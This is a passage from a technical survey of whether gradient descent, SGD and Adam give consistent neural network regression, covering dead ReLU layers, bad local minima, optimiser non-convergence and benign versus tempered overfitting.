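The theorem's practical importance depends on how unusual the failing distributions are. The least-squares lines pass through the origin only if two exact equations hold, one for each side, and a small random change to the distribution would almost certainly break them. *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks* (Holzmüller, 2019), the master's thesis that contained an earlier version of the theorem, describes the failing cases as a submanifold of all data distributions, like a curve within a plane.

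A network of any fixed width can fail on more distributions than those for which the theorem proves inconsistency. The experiment with shifted responses suggests that a network of a few hundred neurons also fails when the lines pass close to the origin but not exactly through it.

Failing cases are also easy to create. One can take any distribution that meets the other conditions and, on each side of zero, subtract the intercept of the least-squares line from the responses. For a fixed one-dimensional data set with no input at zero, adding at most three suitable points is enough. Holzmüller and Steinwart note that an attacker could use such points to sabotage training, and that the attack would work more reliably on wider networks.

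The gap around zero is a more serious restriction. People often shift their inputs to have mean zero, and many distributions then have plenty of inputs near zero, so a bend there passes some of them even if it moves only slightly. The theorem doesn't settle whether gradient descent is consistent for such distributions.

### Bad local minima in ordinary problems

Local minima with unnecessarily high risk also exist for much less special data. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, prove that for almost all practical data sets, the empirical risk of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinitely many of them. For example, if every bias is large enough to keep its neuron on for all the training inputs, the network is linear on the data, and it is at a local minimum when it matches the linear least-squares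 fit. Small changes to the weights keep it linear on the data, so they can't improve the fit.

Such minima exist, but training may not end in one, since gradient descent from ordinary starting weights may never come near a network whose neurons are all on. Holzmüller and Steinwart's result is stronger in this respect because it shows where gradient descent from a standard start ends up.

There is also evidence that training gets stuck on targets that look easy. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, consider a target that is the sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and a network of exactly the same form. The inputs have a standard normal distribution, and the network is trained to minimise the expected squared loss, which corresponds to having unlimited noise-free data. They prove, with computer assistance,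 that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In high dimensions, random weight vectors are almost perpendicular, so nearly all target networks of these sizes have such minima.

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient-based training often ended in such a minimum, and more often with larger networks. Giving the network slightly more neurons than the target made this much rarer. A universally consistent rule has to let the width grow anyway, so these minima may matter little for it. Extra neurons don't help when all the biases start at zero, because all the neurons then start with their bends in the same place.

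### Random starting biases

One remedy is to start the biases at random values. If b_i has the same normal distribution as a_i, half the bends start outside the interval from −1 to 1, and about 30% start at a distance between 1 and 3 from zero, where the six points lie. A wide enough network can then fit the points exactly by adjusting its output weights, without moving any bends.

This agrees with a 2019 theorem by Simon Du and three colleagues. They proved that gradient descent brings a sufficiently wide network without biases to zero training error if no two inputs are parallel. One-dimensional inputs are all parallel, and with zero biases the tangent kernel's matrix on the training data has rank four, so the linearised network cannot fit arbitrary responses. Replacing each input x with the pair (x, 1) removes the problem, which is equivalent to starting the hidden biases at random.

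The failure does not contradict the consistency theorems of Drews and Kohler and of Ji and colleagues, because both rely on random biases. In Ji and colleagues' network, these biases are the initial weights on a constant input.

Both theorems require either enormous widths or extremely small steps, so they don't show what random biases achieve in a network of ordinary size. Du and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this either, because it concerns only the training error. Holzmüller and Steinwart leave open whether such a wide network predicts well on new data. They also leave open whether the bends would move to useful places in a narrower network, which has too few bends to fit the data without moving any.

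*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives a partial answer for the mean-field regime, a limit of infinite width in which the hidden weights can move substantially. When the starting parameters point in every direction, which rules out setting all biases to zero, gradient descent reaches the lowest risk if and only if the function that the network computes converges, in a weak sense, during training. The individual weights need not converge. The result therefore guarantees the lowest risk only where one can show that the function converges in this sense.

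In *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method*, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) prove convergence with random initialisations when the target function is piecewise linear. They describe the general question as open, even for plain gradient descent and one hidden layer.

Random biases can also be too large. *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron* reports a small experiment in which one neuron is trained to fit the ReLU function on the interval from −1 to 1, using the Adam optimiser. The neuron's input weight started at 1. When its bias started above 1, the neuron was on for every input, and the error stayed near 0.02, the error of the best straight line. When the bias started below −1, the neuron was off for every input, and the error stayed near 0.1, the error of the best constant. Starting the bias at zero avoids both problems here, because the neuron's bend then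 starts within the range of the data.

Holzmüller and Steinwart report that initialisation and optimiser can affect the failure in their experiments too. Their proof covers only plain gradient descent with squared loss and one hidden layer, and they leave deeper networks, other losses and other optimisers as open questions.

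## Do stochastic gradient descent and Adam reach the lowest risk a network can attain?

Stochastic gradient descent and Adam can both fail to reach the lowest risk a network can attain, even with fresh data at every step. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves this for fully connected networks of any fixed size whose activation is constant on some interval, as the ReLU is for negative inputs. With positive probability, the random starting weights leave the network able to learn only a constant function. In most networks that probability is tiny, and it falls quickly as the width grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out universal consistency.

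### The optimisers and the theorem

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014, takes the gradient g_t on a random batch, as stochastic gradient descent does, and keeps two running averages for each weight,

u_t = β₁u_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t and v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²,

and subtracts η_t·u_t/(√v_t + ε) from the weight. The first average smooths the gradient, and dividing by the root of the second gives all weights steps of similar size. Both averages start at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ between 0.95 and 0.999.

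The theorem assumes bounded inputs, squared loss, a regression function f* that is not constant, and independent normal starting weights and biases. It allows any step sizes and batch sizes. With positive probability, the risk stays above the lowest attainable value by at least a fixed amount at every step, so it does not converge to that value in probability. The same holds for many variants, including momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop and AMSGrad. Overfitting is not the cause, because the result holds even when every batch consists of new examples.

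### How a layer gets stuck

A hidden weight affects the prediction only through the neuron it feeds, so its gradient has the derivative of that neuron's activation as a factor. Where the ReLU is flat, this derivative is zero, and so is the gradient. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a neuron dead if it outputs zero for every possible input, and a layer dead if all its neurons are dead.

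Suppose one hidden layer is dead. Every path from the earlier weights to the output runs through it, so on every batch the gradient is zero for all weights in that layer and the layers before it. Stochastic gradient descent therefore leaves these weights unchanged, and so does Adam, because both of its averages stay at zero and every step equals 0/(0 + ε) = 0. The layer stays dead. Later layers can still change, but they receive the same values for every input, so the network can only compute a constant.

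To finish the proof, Do and colleagues show that some network of the same size beats the best constant, c = E[Y]. With one hidden layer, adding a small multiple r of a single neuron to c changes the risk by

−2r·E[(f*(X) − c)φ(a·X + b)] + r²·E[φ(a·X + b)²].

If the first expectation is not zero, a small enough r of the same sign makes the total negative. Some choice of a and b makes it nonzero, because f* − c is not zero everywhere and the activation is not a polynomial. A deeper network can achieve the same by passing the neuron's output through one neuron in each later layer.

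The proof covers any optimiser that leaves a weight unchanged as long as that weight's gradients have all been zero. It does not cover AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW was used to train the language models Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). If AdamW shrinks the weights and bias of a dead ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer by the same factor, the neuron's input keeps its sign and the neuron stays dead. Shrinking only the weights can revive it. For example, a neuron with weight −3 and bias 1 is off for all inputs between 1 and 2, but on for all of them once the weight has shrunk to −0.4.

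### An example with one input

Let the input lie in [0, 1], and let the neuron φ(ax + b) start with independent standard normal a and b. Since ax + b is linear in x, the neuron is dead exactly when ax + b is negative at both x = 0 and x = 1, which means b < 0 and a + b < 0. Each condition holds on half of the (a, b) plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of 135 degrees. The direction of the point (a, b) is uniformly distributed, so the neuron is dead with probability 135/360 = 3/8.

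If a network's only hidden layer has ten such neurons, all of them start dead with probability (3/8)¹⁰, or about once in 18,000 runs. Suppose X is uniform and Y = X. One neuron with a = 1 and b = 0 would fit this perfectly, but if all ten start dead, the risk never falls below 1/12, the variance of Y, however many examples the network is trained on. At width 100, the probability that every neuron starts dead is about 10⁻⁴³.

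### Very deep networks

In networks that deepen fast enough for their width, the probability of failure tends to one. A ReLU layer after the first receives only inputs that are zero or positive, so it is dead whenever all its weights and biases are negative. If it and the layer before it both have width l, these are l(l + 1) independent numbers, each negative with probability 1/2. The probability that K such layers all escape this fate is therefore at most

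(1 − 2^(−l(l+1)))^K,

which tends to zero if K grows faster than 2^(l(l+1)). The table gives the number of layers at which this bound guarantees a 95% probability of failure.

| Width l | Probability that all weights and biases of a layer are negative | Layers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/64 | about 190 |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | about 12,300 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻³⁴ | about 4 × 10³³ |

Narrow networks fail at much smaller depths than these, because a layer can be dead even when some of its weights are positive. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) gives the probability that a ten-layer ReLU network has collapsed before training begins as about 1% for width 10, over 10% for width 5 and over 60% for width 3.

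Wide networks are unlikely to start with a dead layer. If the starting weights and biases have symmetric distributions, each neuron is off at any given nonzero input with probability 1/2, so a whole layer of l neurons is off there with probability 2^(−l). A dead layer is off at every input, including this one, so the probability that any of K layers is dead is at most K·2^(−l). For 100 layers of width 1,000, this bound is below 10⁻²⁹⁸.

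### Missing the minimum is not inconsistency

In their theorem, Do and colleagues compare a network's risk with the lowest risk that a network of the same size can attain. Consistency instead requires the risk to approach the Bayes risk as the network grows with the sample. If the network has one hidden layer that widens as the sample grows, the probability of a dead layer tends to zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with Ji and colleagues' consistency proof for very wide ReLU networks. It doesn't apply to Drews and Kohler's networks, because their activation function, the logistic function, is not constant on any interval.

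A wide network is nevertheless almost certain to miss the lowest risk it can attain. In the example with inputs in [0, 1], the probability that none of m neurons is dead is (5/8)^m, which is already below 1% for ten neurons. A dead neuron in a single hidden layer never recovers, so the network effectively has fewer than m neurons. If every extra neuron would lower the attainable risk, the network can't reach the minimum for its full width. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent, Adam and many variants fail to reach the global minimisers of ReLU networks with high probability. This probability tends to one as the width grows, under an assumption that essentially says no network can represent the target exactly.

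This doesn't prevent consistency either. About 5m/8 of the neurons in the example are alive, and the risk of the best network with that many neurons also approaches the Bayes risk as m grows. The increase in risk from the dead neurons therefore tends to zero, even though the probability that some neurons are dead tends to one.

### Remedies for dead layers

Restarting from new random weights is the simplest remedy. In the ten-neuron example, the probability that two independent starts both fail is about three in a billion, and a held-out sample shows which run is better. Very deep, narrow networks need many more restarts. Patrick Cheridito, Arnulf Jentzen and Florian Rossmannek proved in 2021 that the expected error of stochastic gradient descent stays above a positive bound if the network is deep enough for its width and the number of restarts is too small for its size. Re-initialising the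 same network too many times with the scheme of *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) eventually makes almost all the weights positive, which reduces the ReLU network to a linear one.

Using an activation with no flat stretch prevents dead neurons, but it does not guarantee the lowest risk. Leaky ReLU neurons always pass on some gradient, yet Holzmüller and Steinwart's failure theorem covers them too. Analytic activations such as the logistic function also have no flat stretch, and *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) applies its analysis of Adam to networks that use them. However, Do and colleagues note that bad local minima exist for the logistic function too.

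Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each neuron's input. Unless the input is the same for every example, at least one of the resulting values is positive, so a ReLU applied to them is on for at least one example. The usual version then adds an adjustable shift, so training can still switch the neuron off later. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the signal and the gradient a path around a dead layer.

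### Weights that never settle

Adam's weights may also fail to converge because the steps stay too large. Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen prove in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2026, first posted in 2024) that the weights do not converge in mean square to any limit, fixed or random, if the batch size is bounded and the step size does not tend to zero. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, which keeps the weights moving. For networks, the theorem assumes bounded data, a continuously differentiable activation and a positive lowest attainable risk. If that risk were zero, the gradient of every example would vanish at a perfect fit, and the weights could stop moving there.

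A network's weights can keep changing and still give good predictions. Suppose the predictor is a single number θ, and stochastic gradient descent fits it to Y under squared loss with one example per step and a constant step size η below 1. Each step replaces θ with (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηY. In the long run, θ has mean E[Y] and variance ησ²/(1 − η), where σ² is the variance of Y. Although θ never converges, its expected excess risk equals this variance, which is about 1% of σ² for η = 0.01 and shrinks with the step size. A network's weights can also change between values that compute the same function.

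Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen cite a result that Adam with a small constant step size also spends nearly all its time close to critical points, where the gradient of the risk is zero. A schedule could therefore keep the step size constant within each run and lower it for larger samples. This alone wouldn't ensure a low risk, because local minima with high risk are critical points too.

### Adam can converge to the wrong value

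Even with shrinking steps, Adam can converge to the wrong value in a problem with no bad local minima. Dereich, Do and colleagues (*Adam symmetry theorem*, 2025) study estimating a mean under squared loss from data that take two different values. They prove that Adam converges to the mean for every batch size if and only if the distribution is symmetric, meaning that the two values are equally likely. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges to the mean in either case.

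The error comes from the division by √v_t. A rare, large gradient immediately raises this divisor and so moves the estimate less than it should. In the extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0, with ε negligible, each step depends only on the gradient's sign, and Adam moves toward the median instead of the mean.

Adam's error is small with ordinary settings. Let Y be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and one example per step, Adam's limit is 0.0996 by an approximate calculation. With β₂ = 0.95, the estimate is off by roughly 0.01, which adds about 0.0001 to a Bayes risk of 0.09. More data don't remove this error, so Adam with these fixed settings is inconsistent even for a one-parameter model. Larger batches reduce it. Dereich, Do and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex problems in which Adam's iterates stay bounded, the error is at most of order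 1/M, where M is the batch size, plus a term that vanishes with the step size.

Heilman and Mohanty construct an example in which Adam ends up as far as possible from the best parameter value. The parameter x lies between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat in the order (2 + δ)x, −x, −x for some small δ > 0. The three losses sum to δx, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. Adam moves to x = 1 because the two small gradients together move x further than the large one does. The average loss then exceeds the best possible by 2δ/3 in the limit.

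For any β₁ and β₂ below 1, some δ produces this failure, and the same construction makes AdamW and Muon fail too. Adam's average excess loss also stays positive if each loss is drawn at random with the same frequencies, as it would be with fresh data. Neither this example nor the symmetry theorem involves a network with hidden layers, so they leave open whether a growing network trained with Adam can be consistent. AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far, and its average excess loss tends to zero on convex problems if β₁ < √β₂, but Adam remains more widely used.

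## What happens in regression when training fits the noise?

When training fits noisy responses exactly, or much better than f* does, the predictor usually has an excess risk proportional to the noise variance, however large the sample. The excess risk can still vanish if the predictor is smooth almost everywhere and reaches each noisy response through an extremely narrow spike, or if the input dimension grows with the sample. Researchers call overfitting benign when the rule is consistent despite fitting the noise.

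### How n small errors add up

Suppose there is one input variable and a rule joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. This rule interpolates, meaning it fits every training response exactly. As n grows, f* hardly changes between neighbours, so nearly all the error comes from their noise, ε₁ and ε₂. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the error is (1 − u)ε₁ + uε₂, with variance σ²((1 − u)² + u²). Averaging over u gives an average squared error of 2σ²/3. This doesn't depend on the length of the gap, so narrowing the gaps with more data doesn't reduce it.

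In d dimensions, n inputs spread over a region lie about n^(−1/d) apart. If the predictor fits a noisy response exactly and changes little over shorter distances, it is wrong throughout a ball of about that radius around the input. Each ball has a volume of about 1/n, so the n balls together fill a fraction of the region that does not shrink as n grows.

A predictor avoids this if it returns to f* within a distance δ of each training point, where δ is much smaller than n^(−1/d). The spikes then have a total volume of about nδᵈ, which tends to zero, but their slopes are of order σ/δ. Many functions interpolate the same data, so the outcome depends on which one training selects.

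### Interpolating with the smallest norm

Kernel methods make this selection by an explicit rule. A kernel K determines a space of functions, built from combinations of K(·, x) for different x, and a norm that is larger for rougher functions. The minimum-norm interpolant is the function with the smallest norm among those in the space that fit the data exactly. If a network starts as the zero function and its tangent kernel stays fixed, gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the minimum-norm interpolant for that kernel.

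Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, study interpolation with the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower. They assume a fixed odd dimension, inputs in the unit ball with a density bounded above and away from zero, a smooth f* that is not zero everywhere, and noise of 1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the interpolant's excess risk is above a positive constant for every c at once, so choosing c from the data doesn't make interpolation consistent.

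The one-dimensional case shows why no c works. Between two neighbours a distance h apart, with responses y₁ and y₂, the interpolant is

[y₁ sinh(s(1 − u)) + y₂ sinh(su)]/sinh(s), where s = ch.

When s is near zero, this is the straight line. When s is large, the function falls towards zero between the points, which reduces the noise but also loses the signal. For evenly spaced inputs and an f* that is nearly constant across each gap, the expected excess risk is the sum of two parts:

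| s = c × gap | Error from noise | Error from lost signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.67σ² | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59σ² | 0.01f*² |
| 2 | 0.44σ² | 0.07f*² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.42f*² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.70f*² |

If f*² equals σ², the best choice is s near 2.5, which leaves an excess risk of about σ²/2.

Rakhlin and Zhai's proof has the same two cases. If c is at most of order n^(1/d), they bound the interpolant's norm, which limits how quickly the gap between the interpolant and f* can shrink around each training point. At least 90% of the points have no neighbour within a distance of order n^(−1/d), so the errors around them add up to a constant. If c is larger, the interpolant's squared size is at most two thirds that of f*, so its distance from f* is at least 18% of the size of f*.

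Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to kernels whose norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order s. The theorem holds in any fixed dimension d when d/2 < s < 3d/4. It covers the Laplace kernel, which has s = (d + 1)/2, for every d ≥ 3, even or odd. In 2023, Beaglehole and colleagues proved inconsistency for evenly spaced inputs and kernels that depend only on x − x′, under conditions on the kernel's Fourier coefficients.

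A 2024 theorem by Yicheng Li and two co-authors applies to many more kernels, but its conclusion is weaker. For every ε > 0, the error is at least of order n^(−ε). This rules out an error that shrinks like a negative power of n, but not one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/log n. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, shows that for the same kernels the interpolant is inconsistent in every norm slightly stronger than the mean square, even one that counts only a fraction of a derivative. The error in such a norm grows without limit because the interpolant becomes ever steeper between its noisy points. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves that the ordinary error also persists, for Sobolev spaces based on any p-norm with p ≥ 1, where p = 2 corresponds to kernel methods.

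### Partly fitting the noise is enough

Training rarely reaches exact interpolation. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, show that stopping a little short of it doesn't restore consistency. They assume Gaussian noise with variance σ², a smooth f* that is not zero everywhere and vanishes near the boundary, inputs with a density bounded above and away from zero on a bounded region, and a kernel in Buchholz's range. Their theorem covers every function f in the kernel's space that meets two conditions:

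- Its empirical risk is at most (1 − a)σ², for some fixed a > 0.
- Its norm is at most C times that of the minimum-norm interpolant, for some fixed C.

For large n, with probability 1 − O(1/n), all such functions satisfy

R(f) − R* ≥ bσ²,

where b > 0 does not depend on n.

The regression function has an empirical risk of about σ², so the first condition means that f has fitted a fixed share of the noise. It can't do this by fitting only a few extreme responses. With Gaussian noise, the largest 1% of the noise terms contain only about 8% of the total squared noise, so to remove 10% of it, f must differ from f* at more than 1% of the points. In general, f must differ from f* by a constant amount at a constant fraction of the training points. The second condition prevents f from returning to f* too quickly around those points, so the errors again add up to a constant.

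Gradient descent on a kernel's squared loss always meets the second condition with C = 1 if it starts from zero and takes small steps, because stopping early, like adding a ridge penalty, only shrinks the minimum-norm interpolant's components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Only the first condition is therefore left to check. If training continues until the empirical risk is, for example, 10% below the noise variance, the rule is inconsistent for every distribution the theorem covers. Stopping at a suitable earlier time can make the rule consistent and even let it reach the optimal rate.

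### Wide ReLU networks

Haas and colleagues apply this to the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth whose biases start at zero. The inputs are unit vectors with at least three coordinates, and their density is bounded above and away from zero on part of the sphere. Gradient descent with such a kernel is inconsistent if it meets the first condition with at least some fixed probability.

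A second theorem replaces the condition on the empirical risk with a condition on training time. The noise variance may change with the input, as long as it stays above some σ² > 0, and the inputs may have a density on the whole sphere. If the kernel's norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order s on a d-dimensional sphere, the expected excess risk stays above a constant times σ² once the training time (steps times step size) exceeds a constant times n^(2s/d). For ReLU tangent kernels, 2s/d is 1 + 1/d. With n = 10,000 examples on the ordinary sphere, where d = 2, the threshold is of order one million. The theorem proves inconsistency only in expectation.

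Both theorems concern the kernel, which describes a network of infinite width. For any given sample and training time, a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like its kernel, so a schedule whose width grows fast enough fails too. The theorems don't give the required width, and they don't cover narrower networks whose tangent kernel changes substantially during training.

These failures require much less unusual conditions than the one Holzmüller and Steinwart proved, because ordinary noise and a well-behaved density are enough to cause them. The theorems don't contradict the consistency proofs for gradient descent, because those proofs cover training that stops before the network fits the noise.

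### What Kohler and Krzyżak proved

Another negative result applies to every rule that nearly minimises the empirical risk, whatever its norm. It appeared in Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*. A revised manuscript, *Over-Parametrized Deep Neural Networks Minimizing The Empirical Risk Do Not Generalize Well* (2020), restates it with corrected constants.

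Suppose that a rule's empirical risk is always within κ_n of the lowest value that any function could reach on the sample, except for a share q_n of its random initialisations. Then for every n ≥ 10 there is a distribution with f* = 0 and Y = ±1 for which the expected excess risk is at least

1/10 − nκ_n − q_n/2.

The preprint has 1/5 in place of 1/10 because its last step drops a factor of one half.

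The bad distribution puts the input at one of n points, each with probability 1/n, and gives it a random label of 1 or −1. A sample of size n includes some of these points several times and others not at all. At a point that appears N times, a rule with the lowest possible empirical risk must predict the average of the N random labels, and this average has mean square 1/N. For large n, these errors alone add up to an excess risk of about 0.48, when the Bayes risk is 1. Any network that reaches the lowest possible empirical risk makes these errors, however it is trained.

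But the distribution in the theorem changes with n. If the number of points stays at 1,000 while the sample grows to 100,000, each point appears about 100 times and the excess risk is about 0.01. For any fixed distribution of this kind, a rule that minimises the empirical risk exactly is consistent. So the theorem doesn't refute universal consistency, which lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution.

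It does refute uniform convergence over all distributions with a smooth f*, which other rules achieve. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best possible worst-case error for functions with p derivatives, suitably bounded, is of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)). For rules that nearly interpolate, the worst-case error stays above 1/11 once n is large. The abstract of the published article (2021) describes this as a failure to reach the optimal rate, which is true but understates the result. Other summaries report that the error doesn't converge to zero. This is true of the worst case at each n, but could easily be mistaken for inconsistency on a single distribution.

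Kohler and Krzyżak also prove that gradient descent can produce such a rule. Their network has the same form as the one that Drews and Kohler later proved universally consistent, but the schedules are very different:

| Setting | Kohler and Krzyżak | Drews and Kohler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of first-layer weights | n⁴ | n^τ, with τ < 1/(d + 1) |
| Steps times step size | 2n² | a constant times log n |
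| Result | empirical risk close to its lowest value | universal consistency |

With starting weights as large as n⁴, some subnetworks react to only one training point, so training can fit each point's response separately. The smaller range of starting weights rules out subnetworks steep enough to do this. With one input variable and the smallest architecture that the theorem allows, Kohler and Krzyżak's schedule requires n³⁷ subnetworks and 2n⁹⁷ steps.

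### Good and bad global minimisers

For inputs with a density, the lowest empirical risk says very little about the excess risk. Mücke and Steinwart proved this in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* using histogram rules and networks that imitate them. One can start from any predictor g, good or bad, and add a narrow spike at each training point to correct its remaining error there. The result interpolates the data and has almost the same risk as g. With one input variable, three ReLU neurons form a triangular spike of half-width δ,

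[φ(x − X_i + δ) − 2φ(x − X_i) + φ(x − X_i − δ)]/δ,

so 3n extra neurons are enough for all n points. In higher dimensions, a second hidden layer makes it possible to confine a spike to a small region.

Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021) show in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* that once the first hidden layer has at least n neurons, and the others at least two, infinitely many networks minimise the empirical risk, and all of them interpolate. Even when the data contain no noise, some of these networks return almost zero everywhere except in tiny regions around the training points, so their distance from a sizeable f* stays above a constant.

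Some other minimisers interpolate the data and still reach Stone's rate, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the network's depth and the widths of its later layers are at least of order log n. Lin and colleagues start from a smaller network that has this rate but doesn't interpolate, then deepen and widen it until it also fits every response. They exclude input distributions concentrated on finitely many points, so their result doesn't conflict with Kohler and Krzyżak's.

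The theorem proves that good minimisers exist, but not that gradient descent finds one. Lin and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with Adam on a data set of 4,898 white wines, using up to 2,000 neurons per layer. In the runs they show, which they chose as a good example from several trials, the test error did not rise with width. This suggests that training avoided the useless minimisers, but the experiment used only one sample size, so it can't test consistency.

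### Making gradient descent produce narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues found a way to make training choose a good interpolant. They add a very narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one:

K(x, x′) = K_smooth(x, x′) + ρ·K_spike(x, x′).

If the spike is narrower than the distance between any two training inputs, its kernel matrix on the training data is close to the identity. The combined matrix is then close to K_smooth + ρI, the matrix that ridge regression uses with the smooth kernel and penalty ρ. Away from the training points, the spike kernel contributes almost nothing, so the interpolant nearly matches ridge regression. At the training points, the spikes make up the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy response.

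The closest pair among n inputs is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so the spikes must narrow slightly faster than that. With a suitable sequence of ρ, the interpolant is consistent for every distribution with finite E[Y²] whose inputs don't concentrate too much in small balls. This condition excludes repeated inputs, which may have contradictory responses. For smooth targets, the interpolant can also reach the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors. Interpolation by itself therefore neither helps nor harms here, since the smooth part estimates the target as ordinary ridge regression does.

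For a neural network, a small, fast oscillation in the activation function has the same effect as the spike kernel. Haas and colleagues use

φ(x) = max(x, 0) + √γ·sin(x√(2/γ) + π/4).

With their choice γ = 1/5,000, the added wave has an amplitude of only 0.014 but a frequency of 100. It hardly changes the neuron's output, but its derivative, √2·cos(100x + π/4), is as large as the ReLU's. The wave therefore strongly affects training, because the tangent kernel depends on derivatives. If the hidden weights are standard normal, the product of the wave's derivatives at x and x′, averaged over those weights, is approximately exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ) for nearby inputs of length 1. This spike almost vanishes by a distance of 0.05.

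Haas and colleagues tested the idea on 15 training points on a circle, with the first coordinate as the target and noise of variance 0.25. The network had one hidden layer of 20,000 neurons, started as the zero function and was trained until it fitted the data. With the plain ReLU, it overfitted and predicted badly. With the wave added to the ReLU, it quickly interpolated all 15 points and its test error was close to the best possible. Measured at half their height, 15 spikes of this width cover only about 6% of the circle. When the researchers removed the wave from the trained network without changing its weights, the spikes disappeared and the smooth signal remained.

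This is a very small experiment with one simple target, and other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well. A consistent schedule would also have to lower the wave's amplitude and raise its frequency as n grows and the points get closer together. Haas and colleagues say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex architectures and data.

### When the dimension grows

High-dimensional data can produce the same effect without special design. Peter Bartlett and three co-authors analysed it for linear regression in 2020. Suppose the inputs have k strong directions with variance 1 and p weak directions with a tiny variance v, and f* depends only on the strong ones. Along the weak directions, the inner product of an input with itself is about pv, while the inner product of two different inputs is nearly zero. The weak directions therefore add about pv times the identity to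 the matrix of inner products, just as the narrow kernel adds ρI.

The minimum-norm interpolant spreads the noise over all the weak directions, and a new input has little in common with any training input there. The noise adds about

σ²(k/n + n/p)

to the excess risk. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and p = 1,000,000, this is 0.011σ². The implicit penalty pv must also be small compared with n, so that it doesn't shrink the strong coefficients too much. At v = 0.00001 it shrinks them by about 1%.

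The term n/p vanishes only if the number of weak directions grows faster than the sample. Universal consistency keeps the distribution, and therefore the dimension, fixed as n grows, so such results don't establish it for networks with a fixed number of inputs. High dimension can also prevent consistency. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) show in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* that kernels unaffected by rotating the inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, are inconsistent in high dimensions unless the target is close to a low-degree polynomial.

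### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An inconsistent rule may still predict fairly well. In 2022, Neil Mallinar and colleagues proposed sorting interpolating rules into three classes by how their risk behaves as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the Bayes risk, tempered if it tends to a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines and the 1-nearest-neighbour rule both overfit in the tempered way. The risk tends to 5σ²/3 for the first and to twice the Bayes risk for the second.

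For kernels, Mallinar and colleagues relate the class of overfitting to how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decrease. If the i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−α) with α > 1, their formula gives a limiting risk of ασ². If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel in a fixed dimension, overfitting is catastrophic. Overfitting is benign only if the eigenvalues fall so slowly that their sum barely converges.

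For ReLU tangent kernels on a d-dimensional sphere, α = 1 + 1/d, so the formula predicts an excess risk of σ²/d, which is half the noise variance when d = 2 but 1% of it when d = 100. An inconsistent rule of this kind could therefore look consistent in an experiment when d is large.

The formula is inexact because it replaces the kernel's eigenfunctions with unstructured Gaussian variables. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, it gives a limiting risk of 2σ², while the correct value for a fixed c is 5σ²/3. Haas and colleagues prove without this replacement that overfitting with ReLU tangent kernels isn't benign, but they don't determine how large the persistent error is.

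Mallinar and colleagues also trained common network architectures until they fitted noisy data, and generally found tempered overfitting. The theory of finite networks is less complete. Nirmit Joshi, Gal Vardi and Nathan Srebro (2023) studied the interpolating ReLU network with the smallest weights, for one input and one hidden layer. With high probability, overfitting is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error. Inputs that lie very close together can have different noise, so the network needs steep slopes to fit them, and squared error penalises the resulting overshoots heavily.

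Their theorem assumes that training finds the network with the smallest weights, which gradient descent need not do. Haas and colleagues cite another 2023 result by Lai and colleagues, which shows a similar form of inconsistency for overfitted ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input variable, but only when the input values are fixed. They leave networks of moderate width, whose features change during training, to future work.

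## Can a classifier that fits every noisy label still be optimal?

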